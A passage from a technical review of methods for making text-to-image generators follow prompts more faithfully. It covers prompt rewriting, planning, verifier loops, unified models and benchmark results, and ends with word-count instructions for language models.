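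*Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also uses pictures to train its prompt rewriter, FaithRewriter. A language model rewrites a prompt from the text alone, and a generator makes a picture from the result. A vision-language model then checks the picture for a clear failure, identifies the words that caused it, writes a correction, and checks a second picture made from the corrected rewrite. If the correction works without causing new errors, the corrected rewrite becomes a good training example and the original a bad one. Once trained, FaithRewriter takes only the prompt as input.

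The table compares GenEval scores for the original and rewritten prompts. The binding scores come from GenEval prompts that ask for two objects, each in a given colour. The Z-Image rewriter comes from a different image model, and Jiao and colleagues used it without further training.

| Generator | Rewriter | Binding | Counting | Position | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | SCOPE | 0.75 → 0.88 | 0.87 → 0.94 | 0.79 → 0.95 | Jiao and colleagues |
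| Stable Diffusion 3 | SCOPE | 0.50 → 0.63 | 0.44 → 0.79 | 0.23 → 0.83 | Jiao and colleagues |
| FLUX.1-dev | SCOPE | 0.46 → 0.60 | 0.72 → 0.83 | 0.16 → 0.84 | Jiao and colleagues |
| Qwen-Image | FaithRewriter | 0.77 → 0.79 | 0.89 → 0.93 | 0.76 → 0.80 | Liu and colleagues |
| Boogu-Image-0.1-Turbo | Boogu's own | 0.60 → 0.68 | 0.85 → 0.88 | 0.86 → 0.70 | *Boogu-Image-0.1* |
| Qwen-Image | Z-Image's | 0.75 → 0.73 | 0.87 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.51 | Jiao and colleagues |
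| Stable Diffusion 3 | Z-Image's | 0.50 → 0.37 | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.23 → 0.25 | Jiao and colleagues |
| FLUX.1-dev | Z-Image's | 0.46 → 0.36 | 0.72 → 0.56 | 0.16 → 0.30 | Jiao and colleagues |

Under SCOPE, position scores improved most, by 60 points or more on the two older generators. Binding scores improved by 13 or 14 points on all three generators. The two papers that tested Qwen-Image report scores on the original prompts that differ by two or three points, so FaithRewriter's two-point gain in binding is little evidence of a real improvement.

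The gains in position are surprising, because "a cup above a couch" is already clear. The rewrites that Jiao and colleagues print suggest a reason. Qwen-Image put the cup beneath the couch when given the plain prompt. The trained rewriter described a vertical layout with the couch in the lower part of the picture and the cup in the upper part, and the resulting picture was correct. The rewrite gives each object its own position instead of relating one to the other. The model can apply "upper part" directly to a region near the top of the grid, whereas "above the couch" depends on where the couch ends up. Nobody has tested this explanation.

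Some of SCOPE's gain probably comes from how the pictures are scored. GenEval's detector supplied both the training reward and the final score, though on different prompts, and it fails some correct pictures because the objects overlap. A rewriter that learns to specify well-separated objects on plain backgrounds will raise the score partly by making pictures easier to check. On T2I-CompBench, whose scorers also supplied rewards, position scores rose by only 0.06 for Qwen-Image, 0.18 for Stable Diffusion 3 and 0.17 for FLUX.1-dev. Jiao and colleagues report no human ratings.

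Other evidence for rewriting does come from human judgments. On GenEval 2, Kamath and colleagues' raters judged nine percentage points more of Qwen-Image's pictures entirely correct when the prompts were rewritten. Liu and colleagues asked 62 people to rank pictures from four versions of 60 prompts by how faithfully they matched the original prompt. FaithRewriter's pictures had an average rank of 1.41, compared with 3.55 for those from the unchanged prompt.

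### Moving the rewrite into the text encoder

A rewrite affects the picture only through the conditioning. Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade (2026), in *Rewriting Without a Rewriter*, therefore tried to produce the same conditioning without any extra words. They froze the generator and trained the text encoder, so that the plain prompt p would have the effect of its rewrite p′. The main part of the training minimises

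L = (1/K) · Σ_k w_k · ‖v(z_k, E(p)) − v(z_k, E′(p′))‖²

where z_k is the noisy grid at step k of K, v is the direction in which the generator would move it, E is the encoder under training, E′ is a slowly updated copy of it, and w_k weights the steps. A second loss uses the padding positions after the prompt. It trains the encoder to fill them with vectors for the words that the rewrite would have added.

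The test data contain two kinds of prompt. An elaboration prompt states everything that matters but lacks detail. A reasoning prompt leaves the content for the reader to infer. For example, an image of "a cherry tree in winter" should show bare branches, but Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium drew blossoms. A vision-language judge scored each image by the share of requirements it met.

| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Elaboration (%) | Reasoning (%) |
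|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 69.3 | 37.7 |
| Prompt rewritten by a 32-billion-parameter model | 72.1 | 50.8 |
| Plain prompt, retrained encoder | 72.4 | 43.0 |

Rewriting a prompt helped far more when the original left its content implicit. For example, "bare branches" states a detail that the generator previously had to infer but didn't.

The average gain on elaboration prompts is small, but it varies with prompt length. On benchmarks with short prompts, the rewriter added 3.5 points (GenEval), 5.1 (T2I-CompBench) and 5.9 (GenEval 2). On DPG-Bench and DOCCI, whose prompts are already long descriptions, it added 0.4 each. More detail seems to help short prompts and do almost nothing for detailed ones, which fits the finding about caption length.

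Qwen-Image-2.1 gained more, rising from 76.9% to 86.2% on elaboration prompts with a rewriter and to 86.5% with a retrained encoder. Abdulrahman and colleagues do not explain why it depends so much more on rewriting than Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium does. One possibility is that it was trained on more long captions.

The retrained encoder matched the rewriter on elaboration prompts without any words being added to them. To locate the improvement, Abdulrahman and colleagues mixed output vectors from the old and new versions of the encoder. Most of the gain on elaboration prompts came from the vectors for the user's own words. For reasoning prompts, the padding positions mattered too. Filling them with vectors from a different prompt cancelled the gain, so the generator was using what they contained. The generator could therefore already draw more of what these prompts called for, but it needed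 different conditioning to do so.

### Spelling out a request that was already clear

None of these studies isolates repetition. The closest test is LogicVal, a benchmark of simple coloured shapes by Abraham and colleagues. Each prompt begins as a logical formula, and a program called a solver determines whether any scene can satisfy it. Software then expresses the same condition in both a short sentence, such as "Every cube object has a sphere object behind it", and a longer one that spells out which objects "every" and "some" refer to.

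Every prompt also lists the permitted colours, shapes, materials and regions, and gives the total number of objects, from three to nine. Annotators marked every object in each picture, and the formula then determined whether the scene was correct.

Over 355 prompts with one condition each, GPT-Image-2's success rate rose from 0.58 to 0.61 with the longer wording. That is about eleven more prompts, a difference chance could easily produce with one picture per prompt. The results for Gemini 3 Pro Image, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image hardly changed.

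This is weaker evidence against explicit wording than it seems. FLUX.1-dev met 3% of the short prompts and Qwen-Image met 2%, even after Abraham and colleagues had trained them further on scenes of this kind. Qwen-Image also drew deformed objects in half of its pictures. No wording could have shown much effect on either model, so the result is effectively about the two closed models.

The longer sentences explained the logic but added nothing about the number of objects, and most of GPT-Image-2's failures were miscounts. Its success rose from 0.58 to 0.83 when Abraham and colleagues ignored the total number of objects and checked only the logical condition. On the same check, Gemini 3 Pro Image rose from 0.85 to 0.89, FLUX.1-dev from 0.03 to 0.28 and Qwen-Image from 0.02 to 0.14. For the two closed models, a fuller explanation of the logic did not help much, and the test did not show whether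 a better description of the count would have.

To save money, Abraham and colleagues ran GPT-Image-2 at a low quality setting and Gemini 3 Pro Image at a resolution of about a thousand pixels. Better settings might raise all the scores. Two of the researchers annotated separate images, so we don't know how often they would have agreed.

Some of the prompts had contradictory conditions, and the models had instructions to return an empty scene for these. Gemini 3 Pro Image did so for 23% of them, GPT-Image-2 almost never did, and the open models did so at most 2% of the time. Otherwise, the models drew a scene that broke at least one condition. A user who sees such a picture may well restate the request more firmly, but that cannot resolve the contradiction.

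LogicVal also affects how far to trust the studies of rewriting. Abraham and colleagues compared human verdicts with two methods based on GPT-4o, one that rates the whole picture and one that asks a question about each condition. They measured how well each method separated correct from incorrect pictures, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both reached 0.80 to 0.92 for the open models, whose mistakes were obvious, but only 0.54 to 0.68 for GPT-Image-2 and Gemini 3 Pro Image, whose typical mistakes were subtler, such as a reversed relation. Such judges are therefore reasonable for older generators like those in ConceptMix++, but a rewriter tested on the best current models needs a stricter check.

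### Several conditions at once

People often make a prompt more explicit by adding requirements. As on GenEval 2, each one is another chance to fail. Vatsa, Bharati and Singh (2026), in *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons*, a survey, define the interference between conditions as a ratio:

ρ = P(all conditions met) / [P(first met) · P(second met) · …]

If ρ is 1, the conditions do not affect each other. A value below 1 means that meeting one makes it harder to meet the others. Vatsa and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model meets each of three conditions 70% of the time but meets all three together 20% of the time, rather than the 34% expected if the conditions were independent.

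LogicVal provides real ones:

| Conditions in the prompt | Gemini 3 Pro Image | Product of single rates | GPT-Image-2 | Product of single rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | – | 0.58 | – |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

Gemini 3 Pro Image falls short of the product, with a ρ of about 0.8 for three conditions and 0.5 for six. GPT-Image-2 appears to show no interference.

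The simple product is too pessimistic, though, because it charges for the object count three or six times, and the prompt states it only once. The results that ignore the count allow a rough correction. Let *p* be the chance of meeting one logical condition and *c* the chance that the count is also right. The expected success with *m* conditions is then

P(m) = c · p^m

For Gemini 3 Pro Image, p is 0.89 and c is 0.85/0.89, or about 0.95. The formula gives 0.67 for three conditions and 0.47 for six. For GPT-Image-2, p is 0.83 and c is about 0.70, which gives 0.40 and 0.23. Both models did much worse than the formula predicts, so interference probably affects GPT-Image-2 too.

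The size of the effect is uncertain. Abraham and colleagues had only 25 possible prompts at each of the higher levels, so Gemini 3 Pro Image's score of 0.20 represents five pictures. They also drew the conditions in each prompt from different classes, which gives the hardest classes more weight than they have in the single-condition average. One of the hardest classes is the conditional relation, such as "only red objects can be to the right of any object". Gemini 3 Pro Image met conditions of this class 53% of the time.

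Some of the interference may come from the requests themselves. Of the 94 prompts with six conditions, 69 were contradictory. The other 25 were possible, but their conditions came so close to contradicting each other that they may have left few correct arrangements. A condition that is easy on its own becomes hard when only unusual scenes satisfy it along with the others.

The remaining errors would come from the generator. Vatsa and colleagues describe constraint trading, in which a model gets the layout right but the count wrong, or follows a negation but also drops part of the scene that should have stayed. This is plausible because a region's attention weights add up to 1, but the link between the weights and the trading remains a conjecture.

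### How added detail does harm

Leaving out a detail that only the rewriter added is not an error, because the user didn't ask for it. If the prompt says "a glass of water" and the rewriter adds a linen tablecloth, the output doesn't need a tablecloth. Added details can still do harm if they change the request or weaken the parts that matter.

A language model that rewrites prompts from text alone has no access to the images they will produce. Liu and colleagues note that it may expand "a glass of water turned upside down" into a fluent description of water hanging in mid-air. In another case, a prompt describing an aquarium the size of a coffee table produced a picture with a coffee table in it. Using Llama 3.1 8B as the rewriter without further training lowered Qwen-Image's score on their benchmark from 62.1% to 55.0%. After Llama was trained on the checked pairs, the score with rewriting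 was 63.3%.

The results for Z-Image's rewriter are harder to explain. On GenEval prompts that ask for one object and nothing else, it lowered FLUX.1-dev's score from 0.99 to 0.53 and Stable Diffusion 3's from 0.98 to 0.58. These prompts contain nothing to count, bind or place, so the failures must come from the rewriting or from the detector. Long rewrites may not suit these generators, or the detector may be less accurate on the busier pictures that result. On T2I-CompBench, the same rewriter improved both generators' average scores. Jiao and colleagues do not investigate the difference, but it shows that one benchmark is not enough to judge whether a rewriter helps.

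*Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits* (2026) derives written rules about how small edits to a prompt affect the match between picture and prompt. Deleting something that the rest of the prompt already implies usually does no harm, and replacing a descriptive word with a clearer one tends to help. Adding an element that clashes with the scene, or combining things that rarely occur together, tends to make the match worse. By these rules, the risk of lengthening a prompt depends on what the new words add, not on the length itself.

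The Boogu team argues that a rewriter should translate a request rather than enhance it. It should return a clear, consistent prompt almost unchanged, so rewriting should never do worse than the original. But with the team's rewriter, Boogu-Image-0.1-Turbo's position score on GenEval fell by 16 points, even though the benchmark's position prompts are short and unambiguous. That fall is too large to ignore, although the team considers GenEval a poor guide to what people prefer and reports better results with rewriting on a newer benchmark.

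### Naming a place for every object

The Boogu team recommends giving each object a position to get counts right, and its rewriter expands "five apples" into a list that includes where they go. But when Guo and colleagues put positions into their prompts, average success more than halved.

Guo and colleagues' prompts gave a number for each side of the picture and no total, so the generator still had to count each group, while the Boogu rewriter describes objects one at a time. Jiao and colleagues' rewriter did something similar with a prompt for four handbags, for which Qwen-Image had drawn five. The rewrite asked for four handbags in a neat row, each on its own white pedestal. This keeps the total, but the generator only has to put one bag in each place instead of counting a group.

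The tests also differed in other ways. GenEval's prompts include at most four objects, while Guo and colleagues went up to fifteen. The Boogu team developed its rewriter for its own generator and chose training captions that described counts and layout, whereas Guo and colleagues used the same fixed templates for every model. SCOPE learned from the pictures which wordings succeeded. Any of these differences could explain the opposite results. Settling the question would require testing both wordings with the same numbers of objects on the same generators, which nobody has done.

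Listing objects individually probably stops working as the number grows, and it helped little in Zhao and colleagues' test with up to 50 objects. Liu and colleagues also doubt that any rewrite can make a generator draw exactly fifteen identical objects if it lacks the ability. Even for small numbers, the evidence from Boogu is modest. The counting score on GenEval rose by three points, and when the team gave its rewriter special instructions for several skills, text and infographics improved the most.

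### Different words at different steps

These methods all give the generator one prompt for the whole process. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* changes the prompt while the picture forms. It deals with clear requests that conflict with what the model has learned, such as a coin floating on water. Coins in photographs do not float, and the early steps tend to lay out the scene accordingly.

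The method, SAP, has a language model look for such a conflict and write up to three prompts for successive stages. For the coin, the generator first receives "A leaf floats on the surface of the water", and after four steps the prompt changes the leaf to a coin. By then the picture has something flat on the water, and the later steps only need to turn it into a coin. For a fox in a nursery, the prompts start with a dog, move to a Shiba Inu, a breed that looks like a fox, and end with the fox. If the language model finds no conflict, it returns the original prompt.

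GPT-4o rated how well FLUX's pictures matched the original requests:

| Prompts | FLUX | FLUX with SAP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hard prompts from the Whoops! benchmark | 44.3 | 62.1 |
| 40 contradictory prompts written for the study | 57.2 | 66.2 |
| Simple prompts without contradictions | 93.5 | 93.1 |

GPT-4o also wrote the staged prompts, but a much smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B, still raised the first score to 59.5. None of the stages is more explicit than the user's sentence. The early ones leave out what the user wanted, and the picture improves because the conflicting word enters the prompt after the layout has formed. So a clear request can fail because its words affect the picture too early, and repeating them from the first step would not change that.

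In 63% of the remaining failures, the language model had chosen an unsuitable stand-in, and correcting it by hand often solved the problem. Another 33% came from the generator. Even with a suitable sequence of prompts, FLUX could not draw a man jumping into an empty swimming pool or a compass marked north, south, south and west.

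## Models that plan, check and redraw

Staged prompts like SAP's still rely on words alone. Other systems leave the request unchanged and instead plan the image before drawing it, inspect the result, correct it, or make several attempts.

Since another seed can fix some errors, the natural baseline is best-of-N, in which the generator draws N images and the system keeps the one a judge scores highest. A method that generates eight images per prompt should beat best-of-8, but not every paper reports that comparison.

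### Planning before drawing

Some models plan an image by laying it out first. In LLM-grounded Diffusion, a language model reads the prompt and writes a box for each object, and the generator then draws each object in its box. InstanceDiffusion also draws objects at given locations. *Guiding What Not to Generate* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) lists published T2I-CompBench scores for both methods. For spatial relations, plain Stable Diffusion XL scored 0.20, LLM-grounded Diffusion 0.25 and InstanceDiffusion 0.28. For colour, the plain model scored highest at 0.64, while the two layout methods scored 0.48 and 0.54. A box specifies where an object goes but not its colour, and a language model sometimes writes boxes that are too small or overlap.

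A plan can also be text. Janus-Pro is a unified multimodal model, a single network that both reads and draws images. T2I-R1 is a version of it trained by reinforcement learning to write a plan in words before drawing. On GenEval++, a harder version of GenEval with 40 prompts for each of seven tasks, T2I-R1 got 67.5% of the colour prompts right and Janus-Pro got 45%. On counting, they got 32.5% and 30%, a difference of one prompt. The training also rewarded better pictures, so the plan may not account for all of the improvement in colour.

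A cleaner test compares the same model with and without reasoning. *GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) described 300 animals, plants and places without naming them and measured how closely each generated picture resembled real photographs. BAGEL, an open unified model, scored 0.295 when it drew directly and 0.341 when it reasoned first. As with rewriting, some of the benefit probably comes from working out what an indirect prompt refers to.

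According to *Boogu-Image-0.1*, GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro (Gemini 3 Pro Image) owe their strength to several parts working together, but their internal practices remain largely undisclosed. On the English prompts of Qwen-Image-Bench, GPT-Image-2 scored 65.8 for agreement with the prompt and Nano Banana Pro scored 60.3. Because outside tests can score only the finished product, nobody outside the companies can tell how much of that comes from reasoning and how much from a better generator. *Boogu-Image-0.1* compares its own base model with a "thinking" version that reworks the request first, which raised agreement from 52.6 to 55.6 and creativity from 47.5 to 56.2.

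### A loop that chooses negative prompts

Park and colleagues built a loop called NPC (Negative Prompting for Image Correction) around FLUX.1-dev. When they prompted FLUX for a larger donut above a smaller zebra, it drew two donuts and no zebra.

The first component, the verifier, is GPT-4.1, which receives the prompt and the picture and returns a verdict, a score from 0 to 1 and a reason, here that the zebra is missing. If the verdict is positive, the loop ends. Otherwise a captioner, GPT-4o-mini, describes the picture in detail, including the pink icing, the sprinkles and the white background. A proposer, also GPT-4o-mini, then turns the reason and the caption into five short negative prompts. These include the mistake, "two donuts", but also "colorful sprinkles", a detail of the picture that does no obvious harm.

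Trying all five would cost five more images, so NPC ranks them using only the text encoder. Let e_p and e_n be the average vectors for the prompt and for a candidate n, and let v_t be the vector for a key word t in the prompt, from a set S of such words. The score is

score(n) = (1/|S|) · Σ_t cos(e_p − e_n, v_t)

A high score means that subtracting the candidate still leaves a direction close to the words that matter. FLUX redraws the picture with the highest-ranked candidate, the verifier checks it, and the loop moves down the list until a picture passes. If none does, NPC returns the picture with the best verifier score. Ranking the candidates cut the average number of redraws to 2.5, from 4.1 when they were in random order.

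The negative prompt acts only in the first three of 50 steps. Ban and colleagues instead recommended starting it after the layout has formed. But they wanted to remove an object and keep the rest of the picture, whereas adding a missing zebra requires a new layout. The two methods also use different generators.

Negative prompts about harmless details may work by freeing attention for neglected words. The share of attention on "zebra" was 0.034 without a negative prompt, 0.037 with "two donuts" and 0.043 with "colorful sprinkles". Park and colleagues found increases for both kinds of negative prompt in all ten such examples, but they chose the key words by hand and most of the changes were small.

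GPT-4.1 scored the results on GenEval++:

| Task | FLUX.1-dev (%) | With NPC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 35.0 | 55.0 |
| Count | 62.5 | 67.5 |
| Colour and count | 15.0 | 35.0 |
| Colour and position | 27.5 | 52.5 |
| Position and count | 20.0 | 55.0 |
| Position and size | 37.5 | 72.5 |
| Several counts | 22.5 | 62.5 |
| All | 31.4 | 57.1 |

GPT-4.1 was also the verifier in the loop, but this probably explains little of the gain, because a version with Qwen models in all three roles reached 56.4%. A bigger problem is that NPC may draw up to six images but was not compared with a best-of-N baseline. By the same reasoning as for best-of-four scores, a perfect judge choosing among six ordinary images would succeed on between 31.4% and 90% (1 − 0.686⁶) of prompts. NPC's 57.1% lies inside that range, so it could be better or worse than drawing six images and choosing the best.

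### Searching over wordings while the picture forms

Lian, Zhao and Schön (2026) do report the baseline in *PromptSMC*. Their method borrows from sequential Monte Carlo, a family of algorithms that carry several candidates forward at once, dropping weak ones and copying strong ones along the way.

PromptSMC starts four grids from different noise, all with the user's prompt. From the tenth of 50 steps to the fortieth, it stops every five steps to compare them. The grids are still noisy, so it first extrapolates each one to a guess at the finished image,

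ẑ = z + (1 − t) · v

where z is the current grid, v is the direction in which the generator would move it, and t runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished image. ImageReward, a model trained on people's preferences between images, scores each guess against the original prompt. A grid whose best score so far is r gets a weight proportional to exp(10r), so a lead of 0.1 makes it about 2.7 times as likely to survive. The method then draws four grids at random according to these weights, and a strong one may appear two or three times.

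In a flow model, copies of the same grid with the same prompt always become the same picture, so a language model rewrites the prompt for every copy except one. It is instructed not to change the objects, numbers, colours or positions, and it is not shown any image. "Two red birds above a white dog" might become "a white dog is below two red birds". The copies then develop differently.

These are the GenEval scores in percent, averaged over all four final images, for ordinary generation and for PromptSMC:

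| Error type | Stable Diffusion 3 | FLUX.1-dev | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 61.0 → 72.0 | 46.3 → 55.8 | 57.8 → 63.0 |
| Counting | 70.0 → 77.8 | 72.2 → 80.3 | 76.6 → 84.4 |
| Position | 29.5 → 41.8 | 20.0 → 49.5 | 40.8 → 67.0 |

Position improves most, as it did with SCOPE's trained rewriter. The comparison with best-of-N is closer. On Stable Diffusion 3, keeping the image that ImageReward scores highest gives 77.0% overall with four ordinary images and 80.2% with four PromptSMC images, but PromptSMC takes 23 seconds per prompt instead of 14. Best-of-eight takes 28 seconds and reaches 79.1%. PromptSMC is therefore about a point ahead for similar time, a gap that could be chance on 553 prompts.

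The selection also makes the four final images more alike, so a user who wants several different pictures to choose from gives something up.

### Correcting a picture instead of starting again

Editing an image can preserve the parts that are already correct, whereas a newly generated image has to meet every condition in the prompt at once. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with a critic, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that compares the image with the prompt and chooses one of four actions. It can stop, have an image editor correct the current image, go back and edit the previous one, or start again with a new instruction. In the version below, two of these sequences run in parallel and a verifier picks the better result.

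They gave the loop and best-of-N the same budget of eight images per prompt, counting each edit as an image. GPT-4o rated the results on T2I-CompBench from 1 to 100 (these are ratings, not percentages of correct pictures):

| Error type | Qwen-Image | Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | GPT Image 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 92.6 → 92.6 | 89.8 → 92.1 | 91.6 → 91.1 |
| Shape | 87.2 → 90.1 | 88.5 → 88.8 | 88.5 → 90.9 |
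| Number | 87.0 → 93.3 | 84.3 → 94.1 | 88.6 → 93.2 |
| Position | 82.3 → 89.4 | 84.7 → 91.1 | 87.5 → 91.0 |
| Depth | 63.1 → 76.9 | 81.2 → 89.1 | 83.9 → 89.6 |

In each cell, the left figure is for best-of-eight and the right figure is for the loop. Colour was already nearly solved and hardly changed. Number, position and depth improved for all three generators, although the closed models were tested on only a sample of the prompts.

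The loop's advantage grew with the number of conditions in the prompt. On ConceptMix, with sixteen images per prompt, it raised Qwen-Image's rate of fully correct pictures from 92.8% to 96.5% for prompts that added one concept to an object, and from 49.6% to 66.5% for prompts that added seven. People preferred the loop's pictures 58.7% of the time. On a third benchmark, TIIF-Bench, the overall gain was two points. An edit can also break something that was right, and a version that spent the whole budget on one long sequence of edits lowered the score for relations from 88.3 to 80.5.

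### One model that reads and draws

In these loops the judge and the generator are separate models. A unified model could in principle do both jobs, and its developers hoped that skill at interpreting images would carry over to generating them, but often it doesn't. *Reconstruction Alignment Improves Unified Multimodal Models* (Xie, Darrell and colleagues, 2025) reports that several unified models recognise yellow broccoli in a photograph but produce green broccoli when asked to draw it in yellow. *UniCorn* (2026) compares this gap to conduction aphasia, a disorder in which people understand speech but have trouble repeating it.

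Bai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *UniMore*, tested BAGEL's drawing on GenEval prompts for two coloured objects. It drew both objects in 88.5% of images and gave both the right colour in 53.8%. BAGEL also read images imperfectly, as its free-form descriptions of photographs included only 57% of the facts about objects in a reference caption and 28% of the finer details. However, a description can omit a colour that the model would name correctly if asked.

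*Quantifying the Gap between Understanding and Generation within Unified Multimodal Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest comparison for numbers. Its benchmark, GapEval, tests each question twice, once with a text answer and once with a picture. In the number task, for example, a model sees a picture with three ducks and two birds and must swap the numbers. BAGEL gave the right text answer 17.0% of the time and the right picture 8.4% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 19% for text and 1% for pictures.

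BAGEL got both the text answer and the drawing right on 2.4% of the questions. If the two abilities were unrelated, it would get both right on 1.4% (0.170 × 0.084), so getting the answer right in text hardly helped it draw the answer. But the text scores are also poor, and the task combines counting, swapping and drawing, so most of these failures are not cases where a model can work out the number but cannot draw it.

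A model can also be better at making a change to a picture than at describing it. On GapEval's instruction-following questions, which ask for such changes, BAGEL was right 75.7% of the time when it made the change and 59.1% when it described it. Wang and colleagues also trained models on new facts through only image generation or only text, and the models often failed to pick up those facts in the other form or kept the outdated version there.

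Evidence about whole categories is harder to interpret. Li and colleagues found that BAGEL recognised the animals, plants and places in their test 94% of the time, while its drawings of them scored 0.295 for similarity to photographs. These are different measures, so the difference between the two numbers is meaningless. None of these studies tests separately whether a model that correctly reports no lamp in a photograph can also draw the room without one.

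### Using the reading side to train the drawing side

Xie and colleagues blame the broccoli error on captions. People rarely mention that broccoli is green, so a generator trained on captions learns that "broccoli" means green broccoli, regardless of the other words in the prompt. The model's image encoder does register the colour. Their method, RecA, replaces the text prompt with the encoder's vectors for a picture and trains the model to draw that picture. The vectors serve as a far more detailed caption. After training, the model takes ordinary prompts again.

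These are GenEval scores in percent before and after the training:

| Model | Binding | Position | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmon | 51.1 → 76.6 | 44.9 → 75.7 | 68.7 → 71.4 |
| OpenUni | 41.6 → 70.3 | 23.3 → 43.8 | 51.9 → 52.3 |
| BAGEL | 63.4 → 72.6 | 51.3 → 60.8 | 79.9 → 80.3 |

Harmon's run took only 27 GPU-hours, so the model probably already had most of what it needed for binding. Counting barely changed. The encoder's vectors may represent colour and arrangement better than exact counts, but the experiment did not test that.

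Bai and colleagues train the model on parts of photographs, each paired with a phrase that describes it, such as "a pink broccoli", so that the model has little else to draw. They train a separate copy to rank a true caption above versions with a detail removed or changed, then add the two copies' weight changes together. *Ask, Solve, Generate* (2026) lists other methods in which the reading side supplies rewards for the drawing side, but finds none that uses the same fully self-supervised recipe for both reading and drawing across the three main kinds of generator.

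In *Learning Native Reflection in Unified Models with Interleaved Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained BAGEL to do every step itself: draw a picture, write down what is wrong, edit the picture, and repeat this up to three times. BAGEL first imitated 29,529 worked examples, with text by GPT-5.5 and pictures by Qwen's image models. During the reinforcement learning that followed, it produced sixteen different sequences of corrections from one starting picture. A GenEval-style checker scored every picture, and training reinforced both the comments and the edits in the better sequences.

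Let a be the share of first pictures that are right, R the share of wrong ones that the loop repairs, and D the share of right ones that it spoils. The final share is then

a′ = a(1 − D) + (1 − a)R

After training by imitation alone, redrawing fixed 20.6% of wrong images and spoiled 6.5% of correct ones, so the score rose only from 70% to 72%. After reinforcement learning, redrawing fixed 64.9% and spoiled 8.8%, and the score rose from 73% to 84%. Compared with imitation alone, reinforcement learning raised the score on position prompts from 47% to 89%, on binding from 51% to 65%, and on counting from 58% to 68%.

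The formula also gives the accuracy at which the loop stops helping. Repairs and damage cancel when a = R/(R + D), which is 88% with these figures, and a generator that is already right more often than that would get worse. This happened with BAGEL on prompts for a single object, where the trained loop lowered the score from 100% to 95%. The trained model always used all three corrections, even on pictures that needed none.

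Best-of-4, also limited to four images, reached 80% using a version of BAGEL whose generator had its own reinforcement learning. The loop beat it by four points, a lead about as large as PromptSMC's. The loop did much better on the hardest cases, succeeding on 60% of the 62 prompts for which four independent images from plain BAGEL had all failed. Training used prompts and a checker like GenEval's, which favours the loop on this test, but scores also rose on three benchmarks not used in training.

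### What the judge cannot see

A loop can only correct errors that its judge detects. Suppose a system redraws until the judge accepts a picture. Let a be the chance that a picture is right, s the chance that the judge accepts a right one, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. The share of accepted pictures that are right is

a·s / (a·s + (1 − a)·f)

More attempts make the judge more likely to accept a picture, but they don't make the accepted picture more likely to be correct, because the formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts. With a = 0.3, s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, an accepted picture has a 66% chance of being correct. For a hard prompt with a = 0.05 and the same judge, the chance is 19%. If the judge accepts wrong pictures as readily as right ones, the chance is a, the same as for a single attempt without a judge. GPT-4o was fairly close to this in LogicVal when it judged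 pictures from GPT-Image-2 and Gemini 3 Pro Image.

A judge that ranks pictures has the same weakness, and Lian and colleagues give figures for it on Stable Diffusion 3:

| Images per prompt | Best-of-N, ImageReward | Best-of-N, GenEval (%) | PromptSMC, GenEval (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.26 | 75.3 | 79.9 |
| 4 | 1.37 | 77.0 | 80.2 |
| 8 | 1.44 | 79.1 | 80.8 |
| 16 | 1.48 | 77.3 | 81.1 |
| 32 | 1.53 | 78.4 | 80.3 |

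The chosen picture's ImageReward score rises with each increase in the number of images, but the share of chosen pictures that pass GenEval levels off at about eight images. The extra 24 images raise the score without making the chosen picture correct more often. PromptSMC stays ahead but also levels off.

Improving the judge is therefore as useful as improving the generator. *UniRL-Zero* (2025) trained a unified model to answer whether a picture matches its prompt, using pictures checked by both GenEval's detector and Claude, and the model became better at spotting and correcting errors. BAGEL may need less help with spotting them. Fan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on BAGEL's internal state as it processed its own pictures, and the classifier separated correct pictures from incorrect ones with a score of about 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. Reinforcement learning barely changed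 that score, so the model mostly improved at making corrections.

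## The same errors in language models

Language models can help test whether these errors are specific to image generation or common to generative models. At each step, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary, the sampler picks one, and the model continues from the text so far. It has no grid of noise, and two words cannot merge the way two apples in an image can. Yet a model asked for exactly eight words often writes seven or nine, and a model told not to use a word sometimes uses it.

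### An exact number of words

To stop after exactly eight words, a language model needs a count of the words it has already written. It has no separate counter, so it has to work out the count from the text at every step. The number of steps doesn't give the word count, because each step produces one token and a long word can take several. The model also has to plan ahead, because a sentence may need three more words when only one is left.

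In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 100 short questions that asked for answers of 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. A program counted the words, so an unreliable judge cannot explain the failures. The models followed the plainest instruction 49.5% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, at 82.3%, and GPT-5.5 reached 62.7% with its reasoning switched off. The average error was 0.7 words.

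Like image generators, these models did much better when an approximate number was enough. Six of them stayed within 8 to 12 words 89.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always stayed in that range, but it hit an exact word count only 58.3% of the time.

The researchers mainly wanted to compare different wordings of the same requirement:

| Instruction | Answers with the exact number of words (%) |
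|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1 |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5 |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9 |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0 |
| Your answer should have no length other than N words. | 36.9 |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9 |
| Use no word count except N. | 18.7 |

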